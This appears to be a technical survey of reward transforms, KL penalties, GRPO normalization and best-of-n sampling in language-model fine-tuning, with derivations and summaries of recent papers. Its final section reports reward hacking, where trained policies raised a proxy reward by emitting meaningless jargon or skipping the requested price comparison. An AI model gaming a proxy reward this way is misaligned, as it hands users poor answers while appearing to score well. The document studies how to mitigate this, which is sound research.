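u(x, y) = log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

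Korbak and colleagues had to assume that rewards are never positive to give π* a Bayesian interpretation. Here the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is at most 0, so the assumption always holds. The coefficient β also determines how many independent comparisons the target conditions on winning, which is one at β = 1 and ten at β = 0.1.

Wang and colleagues give an example of two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, optimizing the raw reward multiplies the odds of the slightly better one by about 10. The log-sigmoid transform multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, so the effective coefficient for this pair is roughly 255β. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If it can't, the tenfold shift mostly amplifies noise. The transform barely changes the same step at the bottom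 of the scale, where going from a 0.1% win rate to 1% multiplies the odds by 10.1 with the raw reward and by 10 with the log-sigmoid.

The reference value sets the level above which further improvement counts for little. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use variations on a refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal isn't a sensible standard for helpfulness, so there they use the 85th percentile of rewards for each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses.

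When several transformed rewards are added, each has its own effective coefficient. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being judged helpful and a 90% chance of being judged harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw Bradley–Terry rewards have the same sum, so optimization doesn't favor either. The transformed rewards favor the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8, because an improvement from 90% to 99% on one property no longer makes up for a drop from 90% to 45% on the other. If the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum of the transformed rewards equals the log-probability that the response is both helpful and harmless.

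### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which is a stretch with a(x) = 1/(standard deviation). For a checker that awards 0 or 1 and a policy with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it widens the reward range from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which can undo the limit on policy drift that a bounded reward was meant to provide.

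| Success rate | Range after division | Effective coefficient | Cap at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.5β | 7.4 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 0.3β | 28 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.05 | 0.1β | about 23,000 |

Without the division, the cap at β = 1 would be 2.7 on every prompt. The penalty is weakest where the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the more a policy concentrates on a single output, the less the penalty counts relative to the reward. This is a problem if the penalty is meant to prevent collapse.

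The division also cancels other transforms, except for their curvature within the group, because GRPO ignores the scale of a prompt's rewards. If all sampled responses have centered rewards between 4 and 5, the log-sigmoid shrinks their differences to about a hundredth of their original size, and GRPO scales them back up. In groups of two, the curvature has no effect either, since the division leaves only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. In larger groups, the division introduces a distortion with no closed form. For one reward that includes a diversity bonus, this distortion moves the point at which training settles by up to 0.19, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the numerical prediction.

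Standardizing a 0/1 reward makes drift roughly even across prompts only when β is large. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that, to leading order for large β, KL(π_ref‖π*) is approximately 1/(2β²) for the standardized reward, whatever the success rate p, and p(1 − p)/(2β²) for the raw reward. At β = 10, the exact divergences for the standardized reward are 0.0050 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0071 at 1%. At β = 1 they are 0.43 and 5.3, and GRPO projects typically use a much smaller β.

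#### A coefficient that changes during training

The success rate in these formulas is that of the current policy, so the effective coefficient changes as the policy learns. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences for 0/1 rewards, large groups and no PPO-style clipping. If the old policy has success rate p and GRPO then optimizes fully, the odds of success become

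(reference odds)·exp( 1/(β·√(p(1 − p))) ).

The formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. The new success rate determines the next effective coefficient. Training stops changing the success rate once it reaches a fixed point. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above the reference policy's success rate. There may be several fixed points, and he guarantees convergence only when training starts close enough to one of them.

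Take β = 1 and a reference success rate of 1%. The optimal policy for the raw reward would succeed 2.7% of the time. Under GRPO, the first full optimization has an effective coefficient of only 0.1 and raises the success rate to 99.6%, and the next brings it to almost 100%. If training instead moves in small steps and keeps updating the standard deviation, the effective coefficient rises along with the success rate, and the two balance at 14.6%. The same reward and the same β can therefore lead to very different policies, depending on how far each round of optimization goes. (The figure of 51% in the previous section was for GRPO's usual penalty, whereas Mroueh analyzes the ordinary KL penalty.)

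His experiment trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with β = 0.1. Average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate climbed quickly to 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly improved on questions that the reference model never solved. This pattern roughly fits the theory, but the success rates are lower than the theory predicts. At β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least exp(20), about 500 million, so any question that the reference model solves once in 100,000 attempts should end up close to 100%. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The test questions were also different from the training questions.

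#### Small groups

Large groups are a convenient assumption, but eight responses per prompt is common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact average update for groups of any size with 0/1 rewards. A question with a 1% success rate gets eight wrong answers 92% of the time, and then produces no update. In most of the remaining groups, exactly one answer is correct, and the standard deviation is 0.33 rather than the large-group value of 0.1. By the paper's formula, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the average update by about 3 for this question and by 2.1 for a question with a 50% success rate. With very large groups, the factors would be 10 and 2. Small groups therefore remove much of the difference between prompts, but not in a way a developer would choose, because the hardest questions mostly get no update.

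#### What if there is no KL penalty?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticize the division for a different reason, which is that it gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard for the model. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. They set β to 0 throughout, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. The effective coefficient is then zero on every question, and the division's only remaining effect is the outer weight a(x). Their version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, which also restores a uniform coefficient if there is a KL penalty.

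Bay and Yearick describe the bias as a change of objective. In large groups, the division makes training maximize the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average success rate p. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, with a slope of 4.6 at a success rate of 5% or 95%, compared with 2 at 50%. They calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

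It is less clear that this changes final accuracy much. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model reached 52.9% and 54.4% on GSM8K in two runs without the division, and 52.6% in the standard run. The runs lasted only 80 steps, and every variant was still changing. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) replaces the per-question standard deviation with one running estimate for all questions, so the rescaling is uniform. The difference from GRPO's scale was within the variation between random seeds, but the project used no KL penalty, so this result can't show whether a varying coefficient matters.

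*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the gradient's size to each prompt. One of its algorithms samples prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and then divides by it. On average the two factors cancel, which removes the difficulty bias. If the KL penalty were outside the division, the effective KL coefficient would still vary by prompt, because sampling a prompt more often doesn't change the balance between its reward and its penalty.

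### Choosing β for each example

A developer can also vary β directly. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* does this for each comparison in DPO training, with a method called ε-DPO. For a small ε, the method estimates how strongly the policy would favor the winner over the loser if β were changed to β/(1 + ε) or β/(1 − ε). A comparison gets the lower value if the preference for the winner grows steadily as β falls, and the higher value if that preference grows steadily as β rises. Otherwise β stays the same.

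The estimates come from the power formula for changing β, and its logarithm makes the rule easier to understand. For whole responses, the log-odds of winner against loser at coefficient β/λ are

λ·(log-odds under the current policy) + (1 − λ)·(log-odds under π_ref).

With λ = 1 + ε, this exceeds the current log-odds exactly when the current policy favors the winner more than the reference policy does. So the rule relaxes the penalty on comparisons where training has moved the policy toward the winner, and tightens it where training has moved the policy toward the loser. Apart from exact ties, the "otherwise" case arises only because the method applies the formula token by token.

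A reward transform also assigns different coefficients to different pairs, but they are consistent because they all come from one function u. Coefficients chosen separately for each pair can conflict. Suppose A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, so A beats C by 2. With coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.5, the log-odds should shift by 1, 1 and 4. No policy can achieve this, because the first two shifts add up to 2, so the third must also be 2. The conflict is small at each step of ε-DPO, since the coefficients differ by factors close to 1. But after each update, the method sets β to the batch's average coefficient, so the final cap is as hard to predict as with an adaptive KL controller. ε-DPO did better on chatbot benchmarks than most other variants of DPO, including one that adjusts β for a whole batch at a time.

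### Quantile rewards and small β

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, so that ties don't occur, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Z is then known exactly:

Z = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

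Under the quantile transform, the largest possible likelihood ratio is exp(1/β)/Z. At β = 0.1, this is 10.0, well below the cap of 22,026, because evenly spread rewards are far from the worst case. The KL divergence is also the same for every prompt, about 1.3 nats at β = 0.1, whereas standardizing makes drift even across prompts only for large β.

This changes completely when rewards tie, as they do with a 0/1 reward. If the success rate is p, a correct answer has quantile 1 and a wrong one has quantile 1 − p. The gap is p, so the effective coefficient is β/p. At a 1% success rate, that is 100β, about a thousand times the coefficient from dividing by the standard deviation. Matrenok and colleagues give a version for rewards with few possible values, but it isn't the focus of their work.

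They also consider applying a further function f to the quantile, and show that for a whole family of functions the choice of f stops mattering as β approaches 0. The KL divergence between the optimal policies for any two of these functions shrinks at least in proportion to β. The result has several conditions:

- rewards are continuous;
- f is smooth, finite and strictly increasing on the interval from 0 to 1;
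- f has a nonzero slope at 1, the top quantile;
- the developer divides out that slope by adjusting β.

As β falls, the optimal policy concentrates on responses near the top quantile. A smooth f is nearly linear over this narrow range, so it approximately rescales the reward by f′(1), giving an effective KL coefficient of β/f′(1).

For example, the transforms t and t²/2 both have slope 1 at the top. The KL divergence between their optimal policies is 0.010 at β = 1, 0.046 at β = 0.1 and 0.0003 at β = 0.01. The policies are similar at β = 1 only because neither has moved far from the reference policy. Adjusting for the slope is necessary because the optimal policies for t and 2t would otherwise stay about 0.3 nats apart however small β became.

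The result doesn't extend to every increasing transform of a raw reward. A normally distributed raw reward falls outside the family because it has no finite value at the top quantile. Its log-sigmoid is finite there but has infinite slope with respect to the quantile, so it falls outside too. Even within the family, training may not get close enough to the optimum for the choice of f not to matter. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that log t did slightly worse than the plain quantile, and they suggest that different transforms lead to different training dynamics.

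## Why does best-of-n ignore monotone transforms of the reward?

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It uses the rewards only to rank the responses, so a transform that keeps their order has no effect. Squeezing an unbounded reward into a bounded range therefore doesn't limit drift under best-of-n, unless it makes some rewards equal. The drift still has a limit, which depends on n.

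### The proof

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the responses drawn for a prompt, and let u be a strictly increasing function. Then u(r(yᵢ)) > u(r(yⱼ)) exactly when r(yᵢ) > r(yⱼ), so the response with the highest r also has the highest u(r). Responses that tie under r also tie under u(r), so the same tie-breaking rule selects the same response. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so u can differ between prompts.

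Given the same n draws, best-of-n still returns the same text if we multiply the reward by a thousand, divide it by each prompt's standard deviation, or apply the sigmoid or log-sigmoid. This is a stronger result than two policies having the same probabilities.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each response when all rewards are different:

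π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

F(y) is the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. F(y)ⁿ is then the probability that none of the n draws scores higher than y, and F⁻(y)ⁿ is the probability that they all score lower. A strictly increasing transform of the reward changes neither F nor F⁻.

In the three-response example with n = 4, best-of-n selects A with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.240, C with probability 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039, and B with the remaining probability of about 0.720. The table compares these probabilities with the optimal policy at β = 1.

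| Rewards of A, B, C | Best-of-4: A, B, C | Optimal policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 8 (raw) | 0.240, 0.720, 0.039 | 0.021, 0.066, 0.913 |
| 0, 2, 3 (clipped at 3) | 0.240, 0.720, 0.039 | 0.230, 0.704, 0.066 |
| 0, 2, 2 (clipped at 2) | 0.240, 0.735, 0.025 | 0.240, 0.735, 0.025 |

Clipping at 3 greatly changes the optimal policy but doesn't change best-of-4. Clipping at 2 does change best-of-4, because B and C now tie and best-of-4 may return either when it draws both. The two methods agree in the last row partly by coincidence. With only two distinct rewards, best-of-n is always the optimal policy for some β, and for n = 4 that β happens to be almost exactly 1 here.

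### How far can best-of-n drift?

Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws. The chance of that is at most n times the response's reference probability, so

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ n.

The same argument works for a set of responses. If the reference policy shows a behavior with probability q, best-of-n shows it with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, whatever the reward. A behavior that occurs in one in a million responses from the reference policy therefore stays below one in a thousand at n = 1,000. An R/β of at most log 1,000 guarantees the same limit for the KL-optimal policy, so log n limits drift in best-of-n as R/β does in the KL-optimal policy.

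The likelihood ratio has no comparable lower limit. Best-of-n returns the lowest-scoring response only if all n draws produce it, so its likelihood ratio is its reference probability to the power n − 1. For A in the example, this is 0.7³, or about 0.34. For a long text, the ratio is practically zero.

The KL divergence has a limit too:

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

If rewards are continuous, the quantile of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the highest of n quantiles, U, has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since a single draw has density 1, this is also the likelihood ratio, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·Uⁿ⁻¹), or log n + (n − 1)·E[log U]. The average of log U is −1/n, so the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

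For years, researchers used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n when they plotted reward against drift. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so its KL divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69, for every n. The formula gives 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100. Plots that rely on it can therefore overstate how far best-of-n drifts to reach a given reward.

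Beirami and colleagues prove that if all rewards differ and no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long responses, because each has a tiny probability. The error matters more for short answers, because it eventually grows like log(n·p), where p is the probability of the highest-reward response. It also matters when a checker scores long answers as 0 or 1, because many rewards then tie. If half of the reference policy's answers are correct, the KL divergence stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69, as in the counterexample, however long the answers are.

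Mroueh gives sufficient conditions for the formula to be exact. Every response must have a different reward, there must be infinitely many possible responses, and F must be continuous and strictly increasing. No language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length meets these conditions, though models that generate long texts come close. He also proves the upper bound under a weaker condition that allows ties, and extends it to other divergences, including the total-variation limit below.

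| n | KL limit | Total variation limit | R/β for which exp(R/β) = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.78 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.945 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.992 | 6.91 |

So best-of-4 can't make any behavior more than 47 percentage points more common. In the three-response example, its actual KL divergence is 0.45.

Best-of-n also protects against rare behaviors much better than a KL budget of about the same size, because it can only select a behavior that appears among its n samples. Best-of-6 has a KL divergence of at most 0.96 nats and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to at most six in a million, while a KL budget of 1 nat allows up to 9.5%.

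### Best-of-n as an optimal policy

For continuous rewards, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, write the best-of-n policy as

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = n·π_ref(y)·F(r(y))ⁿ⁻¹,

where F(r) is the share of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score at most r. The power can be rewritten as an exponential:

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = π_ref(y)·exp( (n − 1)·log F(r(y)) ) / (1/n).

This has the form of π*, with log F(r) as the reward, β = 1/(n − 1) and Z = 1/n. Best-of-n is therefore the KL-optimal policy for the logarithm of the reward's quantile. Best-of-4 corresponds to β = 1/3, and best-of-1,000 to β of about 0.001. Raising n lowers β, but F depends only on the order of the responses, so the scale of the original reward has no effect. Matrenok and colleagues optimize the quantile itself, so their reward differs from this one only by the logarithm.

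The reward log F has a maximum of 0 and no minimum, which explains why best-of-n limits upward drift but not downward drift. Best-of-n multiplies the odds of one response against another by (F₁/F₀)ⁿ⁻¹, where F₁ and F₀ are their quantiles. For n = 16, going from the median to the 99th percentile multiplies the odds by about 28,000, while going from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile multiplies them by only 1.15. At n = 1,000, the second step multiplies them by 8,400. More generally, all responses in the top 1/n of the reference distribution have likelihood ratios between n/e and n, so best-of-n hardly distinguishes between them.

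The formula is only a rough guide when there are few possible responses. In the three-response example, it predicts that best-of-4 multiplies the odds of B against A by (0.99/0.7)³, or 2.8, but the true factor is 7.2. The exact best-of-4 probabilities match those of the optimal policy at β = 1 with rewards of 0 for A, 1.98 for B and 2.44 for C. C leads B by only 0.46 in these rewards, compared with 6 in the raw rewards.

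Best-of-n can be nearly as efficient as the optimal policy for the raw reward, though it is not itself optimal. For a normally distributed reward, best-of-100 raises the average by about 2.51 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 3.62 nats, while the optimal policy achieves the same average at 3.14. Mroueh bounds the KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy that maximizes a bounded reward within a KL budget of log n. The bound grows with exp(R/λ), where λ is the multiplier that enforces the budget. R/λ must be at least log n, or the policy couldn't use up the budget. At n = 100 the bound is therefore at least 57 nats, which is too large to show that the two policies are alike.

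A developer who likes the results of best-of-n but doesn't want to generate n responses to every question can use this equivalence to train a model to imitate best-of-n. Balashankar and colleagues point out that ordinary KL-regularized training with log F as the reward has the best-of-n distribution as its target.

### When do transforms matter after all?

Clipping never reverses the order of two responses, but it can make them equal. Best-of-n then treats all tied responses alike and returns each in proportion to its reference probability. If the reference policy scores at or above the clipping point with probability q, the likelihood ratio of those responses is

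(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/q,

which is below both n and 1/q. Clipping at the 99th percentile has little effect at n = 4, since two draws rarely land in the top 1%. At n = 1,000 it reduces the largest possible ratio from 1,000 to 100.

In the three-response example, best-of-1,000 returns C 99.996% of the time when rewards are clipped at 3, just as it does with the raw rewards. When they are clipped at 2, it returns C only 3.3% of the time, and no larger n can raise this. The clip at 2 changes the result only because it creates a tie for the highest reward, so a clip at 2.001 would have no effect on best-of-n.

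Rounding can create ties. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, it rounds to 1 for any input above about 6.2. A developer who applies it to a reward model's scores at that precision may give the best candidates the same score without noticing.

Another exception arises when a developer transforms several rewards before adding them. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while another scores 5 and 0. The raw sums are 4 and 5, so best-of-n picks the second response. After a log-sigmoid transform of each score, the sums are −0.25 and −0.70, so it picks the first. Even a change of units can reverse the choice, since doubling the harmlessness scores makes the raw sums 6 and 5. A monotone transform of the total still has no effect, as before.

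Using a different monotone transform for each prompt doesn't affect best-of-n, because it compares responses only within a prompt. Some developers instead sample responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring tenth of the whole pool as training data. A transform that differs by prompt changes which responses they keep.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches 0, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. With a very large β, it picks any of the n responses with equal probability, which is the same as sampling once from the reference policy. If β stays fixed and n grows, its output distribution approaches π*.

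The size of the rewards matters again in soft best-of-n. In the three-response example with n = 4 and β = 1, soft best-of-n returns C with probability 3.93% for the raw rewards and 2.85% for rewards clipped at 3.

A bounded reward limits how strongly the method can favor any one candidate. The probability of picking candidate i is

exp(rᵢ/β) / Σ exp(rⱼ/β) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp([rⱼ − rᵢ]/β)).

No reward is more than R below another, so each of the n − 1 exponentials on the right is at least exp(−R/β). The likelihood ratio of a response is n times its average probability of being picked when it is one of the candidates. It follows that

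π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R/β)).

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the logarithm of the right-hand side is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference policy. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient used here. The limit on the ratio looks like this:

| n | R/β = 2 | R/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
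| 1,000 | 7.3 | 957 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 21,552 |

When n is small compared with exp(R/β), the limit is close to n and the reward range hardly matters. As n grows, the limit approaches exp(R/β), the cap for the optimal policy. The KL bound tends to log n as β goes to 0 and to R/β as n goes to infinity. Ordinary best-of-n has a slightly tighter bound than log n, equal to log n − (n − 1)/n.

This bound, too, ignores where the high rewards lie. Phan and colleagues prove two better results, neither of which needs a bounded reward. For any n, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference policy never exceeds that of the optimal policy with the same β. It also never exceeds the average of a quantity that a developer can compute from the candidates' scores alone,

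D = Σ λᵢ·log(n·λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the probability of picking candidate i. D is zero if all candidates are equally likely and log n if one of them is certain to win. Its average is less than log 2 above the KL divergence of the optimal policy. In their numerical searches the excess was never more than about 0.15.

For example, suppose four candidates have rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2, and β = 1. The pick probabilities are 0.06, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.44, and D is 0.33. The range-based bound for n = 4 and R/β = 2 is 1.05, because it allows for one candidate having the high reward and the other three having the low one.

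Their experiment with eight possible outputs tested these bounds. With so few outputs, they could compute the soft best-of-n policy exactly for each n and β. They then averaged D over 50,000 sets of candidates and found that it followed the true KL divergence closely, whether the high rewards went to common outputs or to rare ones. In a second experiment with 1,000 outputs, averaging D over 16 sets of candidates was enough for a reliable upper bound. These were artificial distributions, so a real reward model might need more sets.

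### Over-optimization

Since the reward model is only a proxy, some of its high scores are mistakes. A larger n can produce worse answers because best-of-n becomes more likely to select one of these mistakes. Bounding the reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose the proxy reward lies between 0 and 1, and 99.9% of a model's responses deserve 0.5 and get it, while the other 0.1% deserve 0 but get 1. Best-of-10 returns a bad response 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 does so 99.3% of the time. Lowering the mistaken reward from 1 to 0.51 wouldn't change these figures, because the bad responses would still rank highest. The developer can make bad responses less likely by lowering n, correcting the order of the responses, or giving good and bad responses the same score.

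Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this trade-off for true and proxy rewards that both lie between 0 and R. They measure the proxy's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards over the reference policy's responses. They then ask how far best-of-n falls short of a chosen comparison policy in average true reward. Up to constant factors, the shortfall is at most

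R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √n·ε,

provided that n is large enough for C. Here C is the comparison policy's average likelihood ratio, which is small if the reference policy already gives reasonable probability to good responses. The first term falls as n grows, because more draws make it more likely that a good response is among them. The second term rises. It follows from the limit on the likelihood ratio: best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so its mean squared error is at most n·ε², and its average error is at most √n·ε.

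Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like √n·ε, apart from logarithmic factors, though it can never exceed R. When R and C are moderate, the best n gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), and they prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. Other methods can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. When ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best n is about 22 and the shortfall is 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the best possible method.

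Best-of-n does better if no response is more than C_max times as likely under the comparison policy as under the reference policy. With an n of about C_max·log(R/ε), the shortfall is then roughly √C_max·ε. A KL-optimal policy for the true reward meets this condition with C_max = exp(R/β). A reward bound does help best-of-n here, but it is a bound on the true reward, and it helps by making the comparison policy easier to match.

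#### An alternative that doesn't get worse with n

The trouble, according to Huang and colleagues, is that n has two jobs. It sets how hard the method searches and also how far it may drift. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the second job to a separate coefficient β. It approximately samples from the optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty, which limits the likelihood ratio to 1 + R/β. In outline:

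1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the number c for which the average of max(0, (r − c)/β) over these responses is 1. This maximum is the weight of a response.
3. Go through a second batch of n responses and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − c)/β.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if the algorithm accepts none.

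This algorithm needs a little more than R/β draws. With a well-chosen β, its shortfall is proportional to √C·ε, which matches the best possible rate. Further draws can't push the shortfall above the guaranteed level, although performance may still fall if it started out better than the guarantee. Unlike best-of-n, this algorithm is affected by monotone transforms of the reward, because its weights depend on the size of the rewards.

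The researchers tested both methods on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. Best-of-n used 8,192 responses per question. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference policy.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 |
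| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n first improved accuracy as n grew, then made it worse than no selection. With the two strongest, best-of-n did at least as well as the new algorithm. The comparison favors the new algorithm, which used the best β for each task while best-of-n used a fixed n of 8,192. On two other sets of questions, many differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, a case where the theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal if n is well chosen.

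Soft best-of-n is another remedy. Aminian and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a larger language model judged the true quality of the answers. Under a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage. Their theory explains this with a trade-off in β, but it compares upper bounds on the shortfall, so it can't prove that the soft version is better in a given case. Their bound for ordinary best-of-n, unlike that of Huang and colleagues, doesn't grow with n. However, it contains the inverse square root of the reference probability of the highest-scoring responses, which is enormous if the top score belongs to a single long text.

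### Training a model for later best-of-n selection

The transform matters again if a developer first trains a model on the transformed reward and then uses best-of-n to select among its outputs, because it changes the model that generates the candidates. It still doesn't affect which candidate best-of-n selects from a given set.

Balashankar and colleagues study this case. Their objective is the probability that best-of-n from the trained model beats best-of-n from the reference policy, minus β times the KL divergence between the two models. They prove that some transformed reward always exists for which ordinary KL-regularized training gives the optimal policy. Finding it exactly is impractical for real models, so their method takes three steps:

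1. Replace each reward with its quantile among 100 responses from the reference policy to the same prompt.
2. Apply an increasing function to the quantile.
3. Train with PPO on the result.

For best-of-4, the function exp(10u) of the quantile u works nearly as well as the best function found numerically. Its slope is 148 times as steep at the top quantile as at the median, so the effective KL coefficient is 148 times smaller at the top. This steepness makes sense because only the best of four answers reaches the user, so a model that sometimes gives an excellent answer and sometimes a poor one can beat a model that is reliably good. The plain quantile and its logarithm are optimal or nearly so for a model that answers once, but both are worse than exp(10u) for best-of-4.

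For safety, the developer should instead care about the lowest quantiles, because an attacker may send the same harmful request many times and keep the worst reply. The researchers therefore use −exp(−10u), which is steepest where u is lowest.

In their experiments with PaLM-2 models, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization than with the best earlier method. Against an attacker with several attempts, the gain on harmlessness was up to 5%. A larger PaLM-2 model judged all the comparisons. The researchers report that its accuracy on human preference data was about 77%, so gains of a few percent may not carry over fully to human judgments.

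When a developer combines KL-regularized training with best-of-n, the limits on drift multiply. If the trained model is the optimal policy for a transformed reward with range R, training makes a response at most exp(R/β) times as likely, and best-of-n then multiplies its probability by at most n. The response therefore ends up at most n·exp(R/β) times as likely as it was before training. For the plain quantile, which has a range of 1, this limit is about 30 when β = 0.5 and n = 4. The range of exp(10u) is about 22,000, so β would have to be about 22,000 times larger to give the same limit.

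## Does bounding the reward reduce reward hacking in experiments?

Bounding the reward often reduces reward hacking, but not reliably. In the most direct comparison of reward transforms, two bounded rewards avoided the collapse in quality that the raw reward caused, but a third led to an equally bad collapse. It is also unclear whether bounds help by limiting policy drift.

Reward hacking here means that the proxy reward rises while the quality people want falls, which is a looser definition than Laidlaw and colleagues use. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from its training runs. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one model produced a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and never mentioned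 a price.

### Six versions of one reward

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Their reward model scored the better of two test responses higher about 70% of the time. During training, they tracked the average proxy reward and the win rate. The win rate is how often DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, rated the policy's answer above the reference policy's.

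They first varied the KL coefficient and the maximum reward separately. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Lowering the maximum reward had a similar effect. The theory predicts this if the reward model overrates some responses, because both changes limit how much more likely those responses can become.

They then compared several transforms after one pass through the training data. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and are adjusted for length because judges tend to favor long answers. A win rate of 50% means no change from the reference policy. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

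| Reward | Bounded? | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no PPO | – | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw | No | 0.10% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized | No | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to running mean ± 1 standard deviation | At each moment | 0.00% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Centered log-sigmoid | Above only | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | Yes | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
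| Centered sigmoid | Yes | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range of scores seen so far. Fu and colleagues propose the centered sigmoid, which uses the reward model to estimate the probability that a response beats one from the reference policy and averages that estimate over ten reference responses. Using one reference response works about as well.

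The table exaggerates the benefit for a developer who monitors quality and stops training in time, because it compares the policies at the end of an epoch, when the policy trained on the raw reward had already deteriorated. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the centered sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. They say its main advantage is that the exact stopping point matters less. When they continued for a second epoch, the win rate fell with min-max but held up with the centered sigmoid.

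### Why did clipping fail?

The clipped reward spans only two standard deviations at any moment, yet the policy trained on it never won. Fu and colleagues don't explain why. A plausible reason, inferred from the formula but untested in their experiments, is that the clipping window moves with the policy.

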